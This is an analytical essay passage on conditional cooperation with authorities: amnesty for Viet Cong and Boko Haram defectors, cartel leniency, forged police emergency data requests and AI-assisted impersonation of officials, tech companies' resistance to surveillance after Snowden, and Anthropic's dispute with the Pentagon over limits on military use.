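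Defectors brought useful information. Ogden Williams, who directed American support for the programme, said that information from one of them, Tran Van Dac, about Viet Cong plans led to the failure of an offensive in May 1968. Williams had an interest in defending the programme, but American military intelligence also acknowledged in 1967 that most of its valuable information was coming from defectors. By June 1969, more than 2,500 defectors were serving as scouts with American units. A scout could recognise former comrades and knew where they were likely to lay mines.

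Spot checks suggested that fewer than 2% of defectors went back to the Viet Cong. This figure is weak because there was no proper follow-up, but the Tet Offensive of 1968 offers better evidence. The Viet Cong attacked cities and reception centres across the country, and there is no record of any defector rejoining them. Many defectors helped to defend the centres. They had already betrayed the Viet Cong once and were unlikely to be welcomed back.

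### Operation Safe Corridor

Nigeria's government has fought Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in the country's north-east, since 2009. In 2016 it set up Operation Safe Corridor, a military-run programme for low-level members who surrender. They are supposed to spend six months at a camp in Mallam Sidi, Gombe state, where they learn to read, train in trades such as carpentry, and attend counselling and religious classes. Crisis Group's *An Exit from Boko Haram?* (2021) describes how the programme worked in practice, based mainly on interviews with 23 former inmates.

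The offer did persuade some fighters. Several told Crisis Group that they had expected soldiers to execute them if they surrendered, and that a radio broadcast or a leaflet changed their minds.

The screening worked badly. Soldiers and allied militias detained men who fled Boko Haram territory, whether they were fighters or farmers. At Giwa Barracks, a military prison in the city of Maiduguri, a committee of intelligence officers then decided whether to release each man, send him to Safe Corridor or refer him to the courts. Former inmates said security officers had by then beaten many civilians into saying they belonged to Boko Haram. Officials also lost interview records as they moved detainees between sites.

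As a result, most of the men at Mallam Sidi seem to have been civilians. The former inmates estimated that at most a quarter were the committed recruits the programme was meant for. It had admitted 920 people by early 2021, which implies at most about 230 recruits, from a movement that American officials had thought could field 5,000 fighters. HumAngle's *‘Repentant Boko Haram’* follows Alkali Musa Kukawa, a 78-year-old man going home for the first time since 2014. He had spent the intervening years as a captive of Boko Haram and then in military camps.

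Conditions in custody before Mallam Sidi were often terrible. Some men who had surrendered voluntarily were held for up to three years, many without contact with their families, and some detainees died. Defectors often keep in touch with people still in the group, so news of this treatment could reach the fighters the government hoped to attract. Crisis Group thinks the news probably deterred some of them. That is plausible but hard to check, because fighters who decide not to surrender leave no record of why.

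Nigerian law gave the inmates little protection. The authorities sent some men to the camp after judges had dismissed the cases against them. A lawyer for one of them argued unsuccessfully that this was unlawful detention. A government gains little credibility from accepting legal limits that nobody can enforce.

The number rehabilitated has since grown to nearly 10,000, according to the government of Borno, the state at the centre of the war (Dunamis, 2026, *Borno reintegrates 720 ex-Boko Haram fighters, says nearly 10,000 rehabilitated under programme*). In August 2026 the army announced that more than 150 fighters, commanders and associates had surrendered in one week, up from more than 50 the week before. The army credited military pressure and efforts to encourage people to leave, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

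These totals count people who finish a programme, so they give little indication of how many former fighters return to violence. A low rate of return among Safe Corridor's early graduates would not prove much either, because some of them were farmers who had never fought for Boko Haram. A useful study would have to follow confirmed fighters for several years and compare them with others who left the group without joining any programme.

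### Leniency for cartels

Companies that secretly agree to fix prices face a similar choice. Each can keep quiet and go on collecting the extra profit, or report the others to the authorities.

The US Justice Department has offered leniency to companies that report their own cartels since 1978. Few came forward at first, partly because officials had wide discretion over whether to grant it. In August 1993 the department made the terms much more predictable:

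- The first company to report a cartel that officials are not yet investigating automatically escapes criminal charges. It has to stop taking part, cooperate fully and, where possible, repay its victims. It must not have forced others to join or clearly led the cartel.
- The company's directors and employees also escape charges if they confess and cooperate.
- A company can still qualify after an investigation has begun, if officials do not yet have enough evidence to convict it.

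Only one company in each cartel can get this deal. According to department officials, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The protection for employees probably mattered a lot, since the executives who decide whether a company confesses may otherwise go to prison as a result.

### When confession pays

Suppose two firms, A and B, have fixed prices. A convicted firm pays a fine of $100 million. If both stay silent, investigators have a 20% chance of proving the case on their own, so each firm's expected fine is $20 million. A confession by either firm is enough to convict both, but the first to confess pays nothing if the authority keeps its promise. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows firm A's expected fine in millions of dollars.

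| Firm A's choice | Firm B stays silent | Firm B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 20 | 100 |
| Confess, with no leniency on offer | 100 | 100 |
| Confess, certain of the promise | 0 | 50 |
| Confess, 70% sure of the promise | 30 | 65 |

Without leniency, A has no reason to confess. If A is certain that the promise of leniency will be kept, confessing is better whatever B does. It lowers A's expected fine from $20 million to nothing if B stays silent, and from $100 million to $50 million if B confesses. B can work this out too, so both firms have reason to confess quickly.

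A modest doubt changes this. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that the authority will break its promise, confessing alone has an expected cost of $30 million, which is worse than the $20 million for silence. Confessing still pays if B is about to confess, but two firms that trust each other can now keep quiet. In general, if a firm expects its partner to stay silent, it gains by confessing only when:

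chance of a broken promise < chance of conviction without a confession

With a 20% chance of conviction, A must be more than 80% sure of the promise. If investigators could prove 40% of cases on their own, A would need to be only slightly more than 60% sure. Firms therefore have less reason to confess if an authority relies on confessions and stops looking for cartels itself. The same reasoning may help explain why military pressure increases defections. A guerrilla who expects to die if he stays may defect even if he only half believes the promise.

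The table leaves out future profits. Suppose the cartel would earn each firm another $30 million if nobody uncovered it. Confessing alone would then cost A that $30 million, even if it fully trusted the promise of leniency. Staying silent would cost it $26 million on average, from a $20 million expected fine and a 20% chance of losing the $30 million profit. A would stay silent, so a believable promise may not break up a very profitable cartel unless fines are high or detection is likely.

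### Testing whether leniency deters

Officials can count only the cartels they catch, so a rise in convictions after 1993 could mean either that leniency had exposed more cartels or that more had formed. To distinguish between these explanations, Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined the timing of discoveries in the complete set of US cartel charges over 20 years.

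Suppose 100 cartels exist and officials uncover 10 of them a year. If leniency raises the detection rate from 10% to 16%, discoveries should rise to 16 at first. If leniency also discourages new cartels until only 50 remain, discoveries should then fall to eight, below the original 10. Miller's tests found a pattern consistent with better detection at first and deterrence later.

This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. Discoveries might also have fallen because the remaining cartels had learned to hide better, and other changes in enforcement could have affected the numbers. Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme made collusion harder, although the data ended in 2003, soon after an important revision to the programme. In *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, a review of American and European programmes, Spagnolo describes the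 empirical evidence as scarce.

In laboratory experiments, researchers can count every cartel because they see what the players agree. In Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues' *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2009), fines without leniency led players to form fewer cartels, but the cartels that formed charged higher prices. Adding leniency deterred more cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. Prices fell only when the researchers also paid players for reporting. In real markets, such rewards might attract false reports, as the payments for defectors did in Vietnam.

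Companies could also exploit leniency. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) uses a mathematical model to show that firms colluding on several products could profit from forming a "sacrificial" cartel in a less valuable one, then reporting it to make convictions over the more valuable products less likely. The model doesn't show that companies actually do this.

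### Broken promises

In the last week of November 1964, about 4,000 Viet Cong surrendered in a single province of the Mekong Delta after a leaflet and propaganda campaign. The Ministry of Information had run the campaign from above, and nobody in the province had known about it. The province had no food, housing or medical care ready for the people who surrendered, and nobody to receive them. Most left within a week, once they realised the government would not keep any of the promises that had drawn them in. Koch calls this a potent psychological victory for the Viet Cong.

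Officials seem to have broken these promises through disorganisation rather than deceit, but the reason would probably have mattered little to a hungry defector. The failure did not ruin the programme, since about 11,000 people defected across the country the following year. Perhaps news of the broken promises did not spread far, or growing American air attacks made even a doubtful offer attractive.

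The government also failed to deliver much of what it promised in 1967. Mainly at American urging, it had offered senior Viet Cong defectors jobs that matched their experience, but most ministries ignored the policy. The army agreed to let former Viet Cong officers take an examination for equivalent rank, but by the end of 1971 none had volunteered. Few senior Viet Cong defected at all, perhaps mainly because they were committed to the cause, but they also had careers to lose. A poor farmer's son could rise further in the Viet Cong than in traditional Vietnamese society. The insurgents' promises about careers were more believable than the government's, which counts against the fifth step of the cooperation argument.

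American companies have stronger protection. In 2003 the Justice Department granted conditional leniency to the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen, which had reported a cartel. The department later revoked the deal and prosecuted the company, alleging that it had kept colluding after it claimed to have stopped. An appeals court refused to block the prosecution in advance, but in *United States v. Stolt-Nielsen* (2007) a trial judge found that the company had not broken the agreement and dismissed the charges. Stolt-Nielsen could afford lawyers to fight for years for what it had been promised, while the Viet Cong who went hungry in 1964 had no recourse except to leave.

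### What victims get

Amnesty often rewards people who have done serious harm. *'Operation Safe Corridor' under the spotlight* (Oboh, 2026) opens with a Nigerian woman who hears that the men who destroyed her home and family have surrendered and are completing rehabilitation. A similar resentment appears in the title of Vanda Felbab-Brown's Brookings report on amnesty and defectors, *In Nigeria, we don't want them back*. In July 2026, Nigeria's Senate urged the government to stop rehabilitating former Boko Haram members and to put perpetrators on trial instead (Vanguard, *Insecurity*, 2026).

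This resentment could also make civilians less willing to help the government. People who live in a displacement camp and see former fighters getting food and training may decide that the state has chosen the wrong side. If they then stop passing on tips, the army will lose their information even as it gains information from defectors. The Soufan Center (2021) warned that lighter penalties for defectors who agree to talk could anger victims who want militants to answer for their crimes.

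Resentment can also make the promise harder to keep, since the officials who have to keep it may be victims too. Many South Vietnamese officials blamed the Viet Cong for the deaths of relatives and friends. They disliked offering amnesty and thought it even worse to give former enemies government jobs. Defectors needed security clearance for the better jobs, and the head of the national police was extremely reluctant to allow it.

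Cartel leniency avoids some of this because only one member goes free. The others still face fines and prison, and customers can sue all of them, including the one that confessed. An army that wants the whole group to dissolve cannot limit its offer to the first person to defect, but it can offer less to people who have done more harm. Safe Corridor is meant for low-level recruits. Crisis Group recommends that Nigeria also prosecute captured commanders and people involved in atrocities, and that it give material help to the communities that take former fighters back.

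That compromise depends on telling recruits, commanders and civilians apart, which Nigeria's screening has done badly. The compromise also gives the most serious offenders, who may know the most, the least reason to surrender. At least twice, the authorities made exceptions and sent groups to Safe Corridor that included senior jihadists who had traded intelligence for their freedom.

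## Forged emergency requests: getting institutional help by posing as an authority

A company that receives an urgent request that appears to come from the police has to judge whether it really does. The employee who answers it rarely meets the officer and has to rely on an email address, a letterhead, a signature and perhaps a case number, all of which an impostor can copy. If the copies are good enough, the impostor gets help that the company meant for the police, without following any of the rules that bind them.

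### Requests without a court order

American police who want a customer's records from a technology company usually need a signed order from a judge. An emergency data request skips that step, because a judge's approval could come too late when someone is in immediate danger. Meta, which owns Facebook, tells police that it may "voluntarily disclose" information if it believes in good faith that a case involves an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

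An emergency disclosure is therefore voluntary cooperation, and companies usually provide it. Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports the companies' own figures. Apple received 1,162 emergency requests from 29 countries in the second half of 2020 and provided data for 93% of them. Meta received 21,700 in the first half of 2021 and provided at least some data for 77%.

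Those rates suggest that an officer's word was usually enough. They don't prove that the companies were careless, since most of the requests may have been real. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B told Bloomberg that companies' safety teams had quietly saved lives many times because the law let them respond fast.

### The forgeries of 2021

In mid-2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to people posing as police. The forged requests were part of a campaign that had begun by January 2021 and targeted many technology companies. Bloomberg reported the campaign in March 2022, citing three people involved in the investigation. Investigators linked some of the requests to a group called Recursion Team. According to the South China Morning Post's *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*, security researchers suspected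 that some of the forgers were minors in Britain and the United States.

Bloomberg's sources thought the forgers used the data mainly for financial fraud, and one knew of harassment campaigns. According to a later Bloomberg report, which SoyaCincau summarises, the data was also used for blackmail and sexual extortion, with children among the victims.

The chat platform Discord also answered a forged request. Its staff had confirmed that the request came from a genuine police account, but this check did not show who was using the account. They learned only later that an outsider had taken it over.

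### From the 2024 warning to 2026

In August 2024 the FBI noticed criminals discussing forged emergency requests more often in online forums, where some also offered access to stolen government email accounts. That November, the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies about these requests. In one case, a forger sent PayPal a request about a supposed child-trafficking investigation, with a case number and a legal code, but PayPal refused it. Other forgers wrote that someone would suffer greatly or die unless the company released the information at once. The FBI explained that criminals exploit the need for speed to cut the review short. heise online's *Targeting user data* reported similar frauds in Germany, where forgers posed as police.

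Forged requests continued after the warning. In 2025 the American cable company Charter Communications received an emergency email, supposedly from a police officer in Florida. According to Jacobs's *Hackers are pretending to be cops*, the company handed over a New York gamer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address within minutes. The sender belonged to a group that sells people's private details. The case became public after a member of the group spoke to the magazine WIRED.

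In September 2025 Google confirmed that criminals had opened a false account on the portal police use to send it requests. Google disabled the account, and nobody had used it to request or view user data, according to ThaiCERT's *Cybercrime Group Breaches Google Law Enforcement Request System* (2025).

These cases don't show how many forgeries succeed, because a company that never notices a forgery records it as a genuine emergency request that it fulfilled.

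### Why a uniform works

People responded to the appearance of authority long before email. In Bickman's *The Social Power of a Uniform* (1974), an experimenter dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped pedestrians and asked them to pick up a paper bag, give a stranger a dime or move away from a bus stop. Police1 describes the guard's uniform as grey and similar to a police officer's, with a badge.

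People complied more with the guard than with the civilian or the milkman. According to Coglode, a website about behavioural research, there were 153 pedestrians, and 89% gave the dime for a stranger's parking when the guard asked, compared with 33% when the civilian did. The milkman also wore a uniform, so his lower success suggests that people were responding to the guard's apparent authority and not just to a uniform.

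A guard has no power to make a passer-by pay for someone else's parking, so the pedestrians treated the uniform as having more authority than the job gives. In a second experiment, Bickman found that whether the guard stayed to watch made little difference, and he concluded that the guard's power probably rested on legitimacy rather than fear of what he might do. If so, the pedestrians behaved as step 3 of the cooperation argument predicts, but they were helping someone who was only posing as a guard.

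Police1 mentions another study in which drivers committed far fewer turning violations when a person in a police-style uniform stood near the corner. The uniform had no badge and did not match any local force's.

A pedestrian stood to lose only a dime and had seconds to decide. Company employees have procedures and can consult lawyers, so Bickman's rates are a poor guide to how often they would be fooled. But checking seemed unnecessary to both the pedestrian and the Charter employee, because most people who appear to be police officers are genuine.

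### Cloned voices and false officials

AI makes it easier to imitate a particular official. In May 2025, American investigators were looking into messages and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. Some people who took the calls heard a voice that sounded like hers and may have been AI-generated.

The next month, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*. In the cable, the department judged that the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) quotes an official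 who called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated".

Other impostors got further:

- An AI-generated version of Singapore's prime minister joined a Zoom call and thanked a man for his time. The man lost US$3.8 million, as Beltran (2026) recounts in *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*
- British Prime Minister Andy Burnham exchanged messages with a false Susie Wiles before he grew suspicious and stopped, according to unnamed officials cited in ABC7 Los Angeles' *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026). The report does not specify whether this impostor used AI.
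- Mexican authorities arrested a former state treasurer, his family and a bodyguard on suspicion of using cloned voices in a scheme to extort judges, governors and presidential staff. The Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) says the alleged scheme raised "substantial amounts of money".

Some impostors use the FBI's name. In 2026 the FBI described AI-generated videos in which a senior FBI leader seemed to urge fraud victims to report to the bureau's crime-complaint website. The link led to a fake copy of the site, so people who were trying to help the FBI, or to get help from it, gave their reports to criminals.

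Impostors can also exploit people's fear of federal agents. In autumn 2025 the FBI warned police agencies that criminals posing as immigration agents had robbed, kidnapped and sexually assaulted people in several states. It urged officers to identify themselves clearly and let civilians check who they are. An agent who hides his face and badge is easy to imitate, and a frightened resident may not dare to ask for proof.

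### How much money impostors take

Most of the recorded losses come from ordinary people who paid someone they took for an official. Two American agencies publish totals.

| Government impersonation in the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the FBI | 17,367 | 32,424 |
| Losses reported to the FBI | $406 million | $798 million |
| Losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | $789 million | about $920 million |

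Losses nearly doubled in the FBI figures reported by MeriTalk (2026), but rose by about 17% in the FTC's (2026). The agencies collect reports separately, so part of the FBI's increase may come from more victims choosing to report to it. Growth seems to have continued in 2026. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses from January 2025 to July 2026. Subtracting the 2025 totals leaves roughly 4,100 complaints a month in 2026, up from 2,700 in 2025, if the FBI counted the same kinds of scam in both periods.

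GovExec's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) reports that only 260 of these complaints mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $7 million. That is under 1% of both total complaints and total losses. The true share must be higher, because victims fooled by a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned. Still, most of these scammers probably didn't use AI and relied on phone calls and threats of arrest.

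Losses per complaint were much larger where victims found it harder to check the scammer's claims. Scams about missed jury duty cost victims about $5,300 per complaint. Scams in which people posed as foreign police or diplomats, sometimes in false uniforms on a mock set of an official building, cost about $77,000 on average. The FBI notes that victims struggle to verify threats from unknown officials overseas, but the scammers may also have picked richer targets.

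### Checks and their costs

After the 2022 reports, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, recommended that companies call back to confirm requests and push police to use dedicated portals, according to Android Authority. Companies can also require a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Or they can require approval from a second person, either on their own staff or at the police agency. Apple's guidelines already allowed its staff to contact the requesting officer's supervisor.

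| Check | What it can stop | Weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back to an independently found number | Requests from a hijacked email account | A small police station may not answer at night |
| Digital signature | Invented or altered documents | Every agency needs a key, and a thief can use a stolen one |
| Verified portal | Requests from unknown senders | Staff must vet each agency, and a false account may get through |
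| Second approver | A story that fools one hurried employee | Two people must be available, and both may trust the same false document |

A call-back works only if the company finds the number itself. The FBI's 2024 notice advises a doubtful reviewer to contact both the sender and the authority that supposedly issued the request. Replying to the sender would have been useless in Discord's case, because the impostor controlled the account. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) more clearly tells people to find a phone number independently and call it. Scammers seem to worry about second opinions, since they often urge victims not to tell their families or banks about the call.

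Signatures and portals are hard to introduce because tens of thousands of law enforcement agencies around the world send these requests, under different laws, and no central system handles them. A large city force can manage keys and accounts for its officers, but a village force may send one emergency request in several years, and its officer might have to register for the portal while someone's life is in danger. If companies keep accepting email to accommodate such officers, forgers can use it too.

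Governments face the same problem with their own messages. After the Rubio case, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked whether the State Department was adopting technical methods to authenticate official communications.

### When a delay is worth it

A check delays real emergencies as well as forged ones. It does more good than harm when:

q × s × H > (1 − q) × L

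Here *q* is the share of requests that are forged, *s* is the share of forgeries the check stops, and *H* is the average harm when an impostor gets the data. *L* is the average harm from delaying a real request. Suppose the check stops 90% of forgeries, and a successful forgery does 50 times as much harm as a delay. If 1% of requests are forged, the left side is 0.45 *L* and the right is 0.99 *L*, so the company should answer at once. If 5% are forged, the left side is 2.25 *L* and the right is 0.95 *L*, so it should check. The two sides are equal when just over 2% of requests are forged.

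A small rise in forgery can therefore justify checking every request. If 5% of requests are forged, this delays 95 real requests for every five false ones. The real officers face these delays because of forgeries they had no part in, much as police in one city may receive fewer calls after police in another city kill someone.

Companies would like to check only the requests that can wait, but a forger can describe whatever emergency makes waiting seem most dangerous, which is presumably why forged requests mention child trafficking and imminent death. A company can limit the damage by releasing only what the emergency requires, such as a location, and holding the rest until it has called back to verify the request. This works less well when the impostor wants the location, as a stalker might.

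### What fraud can and cannot capture

The forged requests show that a rival without limits can get equal help when the help is quick and one-off, which contradicts step 5 of the cooperation argument. Apple, Meta, Discord and Charter gave impostors the kind of data they give police, apparently for the same reason. The more readily institutions trust the police, the more an impostor gains by posing as them, so impostors get some of the benefit of police legitimacy.

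Once discovered, these frauds also reduce the cooperation available to real police. Meta blocks accounts it knows to be compromised, and most big technology companies now vet requests through special forms, according to TechRadar's *Hackers posing as law enforcement are tricking Big Tech*. These precautions are sensible, but each adds a step for real officers. It is unclear how much time the steps take in practice, and some may save time once an agency has registered.

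Fraud works less well when help requires repeated contact. Charter's employee made one decision within minutes, whereas Burnham kept exchanging messages until something seemed wrong. A handler who meets an informant every week has many chances to notice an impostor and usually knows another way to reach the real person. The same is true of a company security team that has worked with one FBI office for years. The FBI's 2024 notice advises companies to build such relationships with their local field office.

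An established relationship protects an institution mainly because it provides a separate way to check a request. Long contact alone is not enough. Romance and confidence scams often depend on weeks or months of conversation, and their victims may know the scammer only through a channel he controls. The FBI recorded $929 million in losses to these scams in 2025, more than to government impersonation.

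Courts also provide a way to verify requests. Criminals forge subpoenas and international legal requests as well as emergency requests, so a document that looks like a court order proves little by itself. But a judge approves a real order and the court keeps a record of it, so a forgery with a copied signature will fail if the company calls the court and the clerk finds no such case.

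## Technology companies and intelligence agencies after Snowden

Unlike Charter and Discord, which saw the forged requests they answered, Google and Yahoo received no request. They learned from a newspaper in 2013 that a real government agency had been copying their customers' data.

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing stories about secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked at the agency, had given journalists a large collection of the documents.

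### What the documents revealed

One programme, PRISM, collected emails, chats and files from nine American internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. An NSA slide described the data as coming directly from the companies' servers, but the companies denied giving the agency such access. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, later explained that the government chooses a foreigner abroad and sends the company an identifier, such as his email address. The company must then hand over messages to and from that address. A special surveillance court approves the general rules for choosing targets, but not each target. Yahoo had fought an early version of these orders in secret, but lost in 2008 after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day.

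The same court ordered telephone companies to hand over bulk records of their customers' calls. The records covered who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. In August 2013 a judge on the court noted that no company had ever challenged one of these orders.

Google and Yahoo had no chance to challenge MUSCULAR, a programme in which the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, tapped the private links between each company's data centres abroad. The Washington Post reported in October 2013 that the programme had sent 181 million records to NSA headquarters in 30 days. The NSA said it sought only valid foreign intelligence targets.

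| Programme | What the companies did | What American courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Obeyed orders about particular targets | Several appeals courts upheld the collection |
| Telephone records | Obeyed orders for records in bulk | Two appeals courts found the programme unlawful |
| MUSCULAR | Nothing, since they did not know | No major ruling |

The surveillance court had approved the telephone programme dozens of times. But in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress ended the bulk collection the same year. A court in California agreed with the New York ruling in 2020. The Oversight Board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Courts were much more favourable to PRISM, although a trial judge later found some of the FBI's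 searches of the collected messages unconstitutional.

The companies' anger did not correspond to what courts ruled unlawful. Google's chief legal officer said the company was outraged by MUSCULAR, which no court had ruled unlawful, while telephone companies put up little resistance to a programme that courts later did.

### How companies resisted

*Surveillance Intermediaries* (Rozenshtein, 2018) examines how companies like Apple, Google and Facebook constrain government surveillance, which relies on their cooperation. These companies stand between investigators and people's personal information, and *Developments in the Law* (2018), a Harvard Law Review article, notes that they can make that information easier or harder to get. According to Rozenshtein, a company can make it harder by insisting on every legal formality and going to court, by redesigning its products so that it has less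 to hand over, or by winning over customers and politicians.

Google had published counts of government requests since 2010, but the law barred it from including secret national security orders. After Snowden's disclosures in 2013, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the surveillance court for permission to publish counts of these orders. In January 2014 the government agreed to let them give broad ranges, such as 0 to 999. Twitter sued for the right to publish more detail and eventually lost.

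Google sped up work on encrypting the links between its data centres, and Yahoo had encrypted its own by the spring of 2014. This made tapping the links far less useful but left PRISM intact, because the companies still held the keys and had to obey orders.

In September 2014 Apple released iPhone software that prevented the company from unlocking a phone without the owner's passcode. According to federal prosecutors, Apple had helped to unlock at least 70 iPhones under court orders since 2008. It could not do this for phones running the new software, even when investigators had a valid warrant. Google announced similar plans for Android phones.

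### The San Bernardino phone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI had the husband's work iPhone, but it might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. Apple had already given investigators the phone's online backups, the latest from about six weeks before the attack. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the erasure and let a computer try passcodes quickly.

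Apple refused, arguing that the court had no power to make it build a tool to defeat its own security, and that governments would demand the same tool for other phones. The dispute was over how much work the law could force a company to do. Nobody seriously disputed the FBI's right to search the phone, which belonged to the husband's employer, a county government that had consented.

No court settled that question. After six weeks the FBI dropped the case because an outside firm had unlocked the phone, reportedly for about $900,000. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that poor communication inside the FBI had delayed the search for outside help, and that one firm was close to a solution when prosecutors went to court. In this case, Apple's refusal caused the FBI some delay and expense, but the FBI still got the data.

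### How much help the agencies lost

Compelled cooperation grew after 2013. The table compares Google's figures for American requests in the second half of 2012 with the figures *Developments in the Law* gives for a later six-month period.

| Requests to Google | Late 2012 | Later six-month period |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 8,438 | 16,823 |
| Share that produced at least some data | 88% | about 80% |
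| Requests that produced data | about 7,400 | about 13,500 |

Google rejected a larger share of requests, but the number that produced data still rose by about 80%. PRISM and related collection under the same law also expanded. The government reported about 89,000 foreign targets in 2013 and about 269,000 in 2023. Companies also continued to help voluntarily by granting most emergency requests.

Before 2013, companies had left data unencrypted or kept the keys, usually for their own convenience, which made investigators' work easier. After the Snowden disclosures, companies took more care to close these gaps, and some designed products so that even they could not access the data. Request counts do not measure what the agencies lost as a result.

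FBI director James Comey warned in 2014 that investigators increasingly could not read what a warrant entitled them to read. James Clapper, the head of US intelligence, later estimated that Snowden's disclosures had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. To support its case, the FBI reported that it had failed to get into 7,775 devices in one year. In 2018 the Washington Post revealed that the bureau had counted many devices more than once and that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

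Even by the corrected figure, many investigators had a judge's permission to seek evidence but did not get it. The figure does not show how many cases failed as a result, because investigators may have obtained the same messages from a backup, another person's phone or a telephone company.

### Principle and profit

Companies also risked losing customers. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud providers could lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion in foreign sales over three years. The lower figure was based on losing about 10% of the foreign market to rivals, and the higher one on losing about 20%. An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the loss could reach $180 billion.

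These were forecasts based on assumed market shares. Some losses did follow, as when the German government ended a contract with the American phone company Verizon in 2014. But revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the largest, rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. It might have grown faster without Snowden's disclosures, but the increase suggests that foreign customers had not abandoned it.

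The fear of lost sales could have motivated companies even if the losses were small. Principle and profit both favoured encryption, so its adoption is weaker evidence of which mattered more than Apple's conduct elsewhere. In 2018 Apple moved Chinese customers' online data, and the keys to it, to China, where the law would have let the authorities demand the data directly. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had also dropped a plan to fully encrypt backups after the FBI objected, though Reuters could not establish exactly why. Apple's resistance to governments seems to have depended a good deal on what each could do to its business.

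### Britain and Apple's encrypted backups

In 2022, Apple introduced fully encrypted backups, called Advanced Data Protection. The keys stay on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the backup even when it receives a lawful request. The British government responded with a secret order called a technical capability notice, which requires a company to keep the ability to provide data. According to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the order would have applied to customers anywhere in the world.

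In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, suggests that this effectively complied with the notice for British customers, because Apple keeps the keys to ordinary backups. The order also caused a dispute with the United States. President Trump compared it to something one hears about in China, and his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop it. Britain then issued a narrower demand covering only British users, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*. Apple challenged this demand too, in July 2026.

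A British government spokesperson told Martin that judges can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that such decisions should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This is a reasonable objection to relying on companies to limit surveillance, since Apple is unelected. But searching one suspect's car doesn't make other people's cars less secure, whereas withdrawing the feature removed a protection from people who weren't suspected of anything. A tribunal will consider in 2027 whether the order was lawful.

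### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The AI company Anthropic was a willing partner of the US Defense Department before the two fell out. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the department. By February 2026 its model, Claude, was the only large language model authorised on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Fortune (2026).

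The contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to allow any lawful use. According to PPC Land, Amodei refused to drop the two limits and estimated that Anthropic already supported 98% to 99% of potential applications. The disagreement may have been wider than his estimate suggests, because Fortune reported that Anthropic also banned lethal uses. Officials threatened to invoke Cold War-era legislation to force the company to comply (Ford, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*).

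The Pentagon's position treats legality as a sufficient limit. The telephone records programme helps explain why a supplier might disagree. For years, government lawyers and a secret court considered it lawful to collect millions of Americans' records, so a company that had agreed to "any lawful use" in 2012 would have agreed to help collect them. A government's promise to obey the law is much less reassuring to a supplier if the government can interpret the law in secret.

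After Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The ruling allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude but not to punish the company more widely for refusing (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

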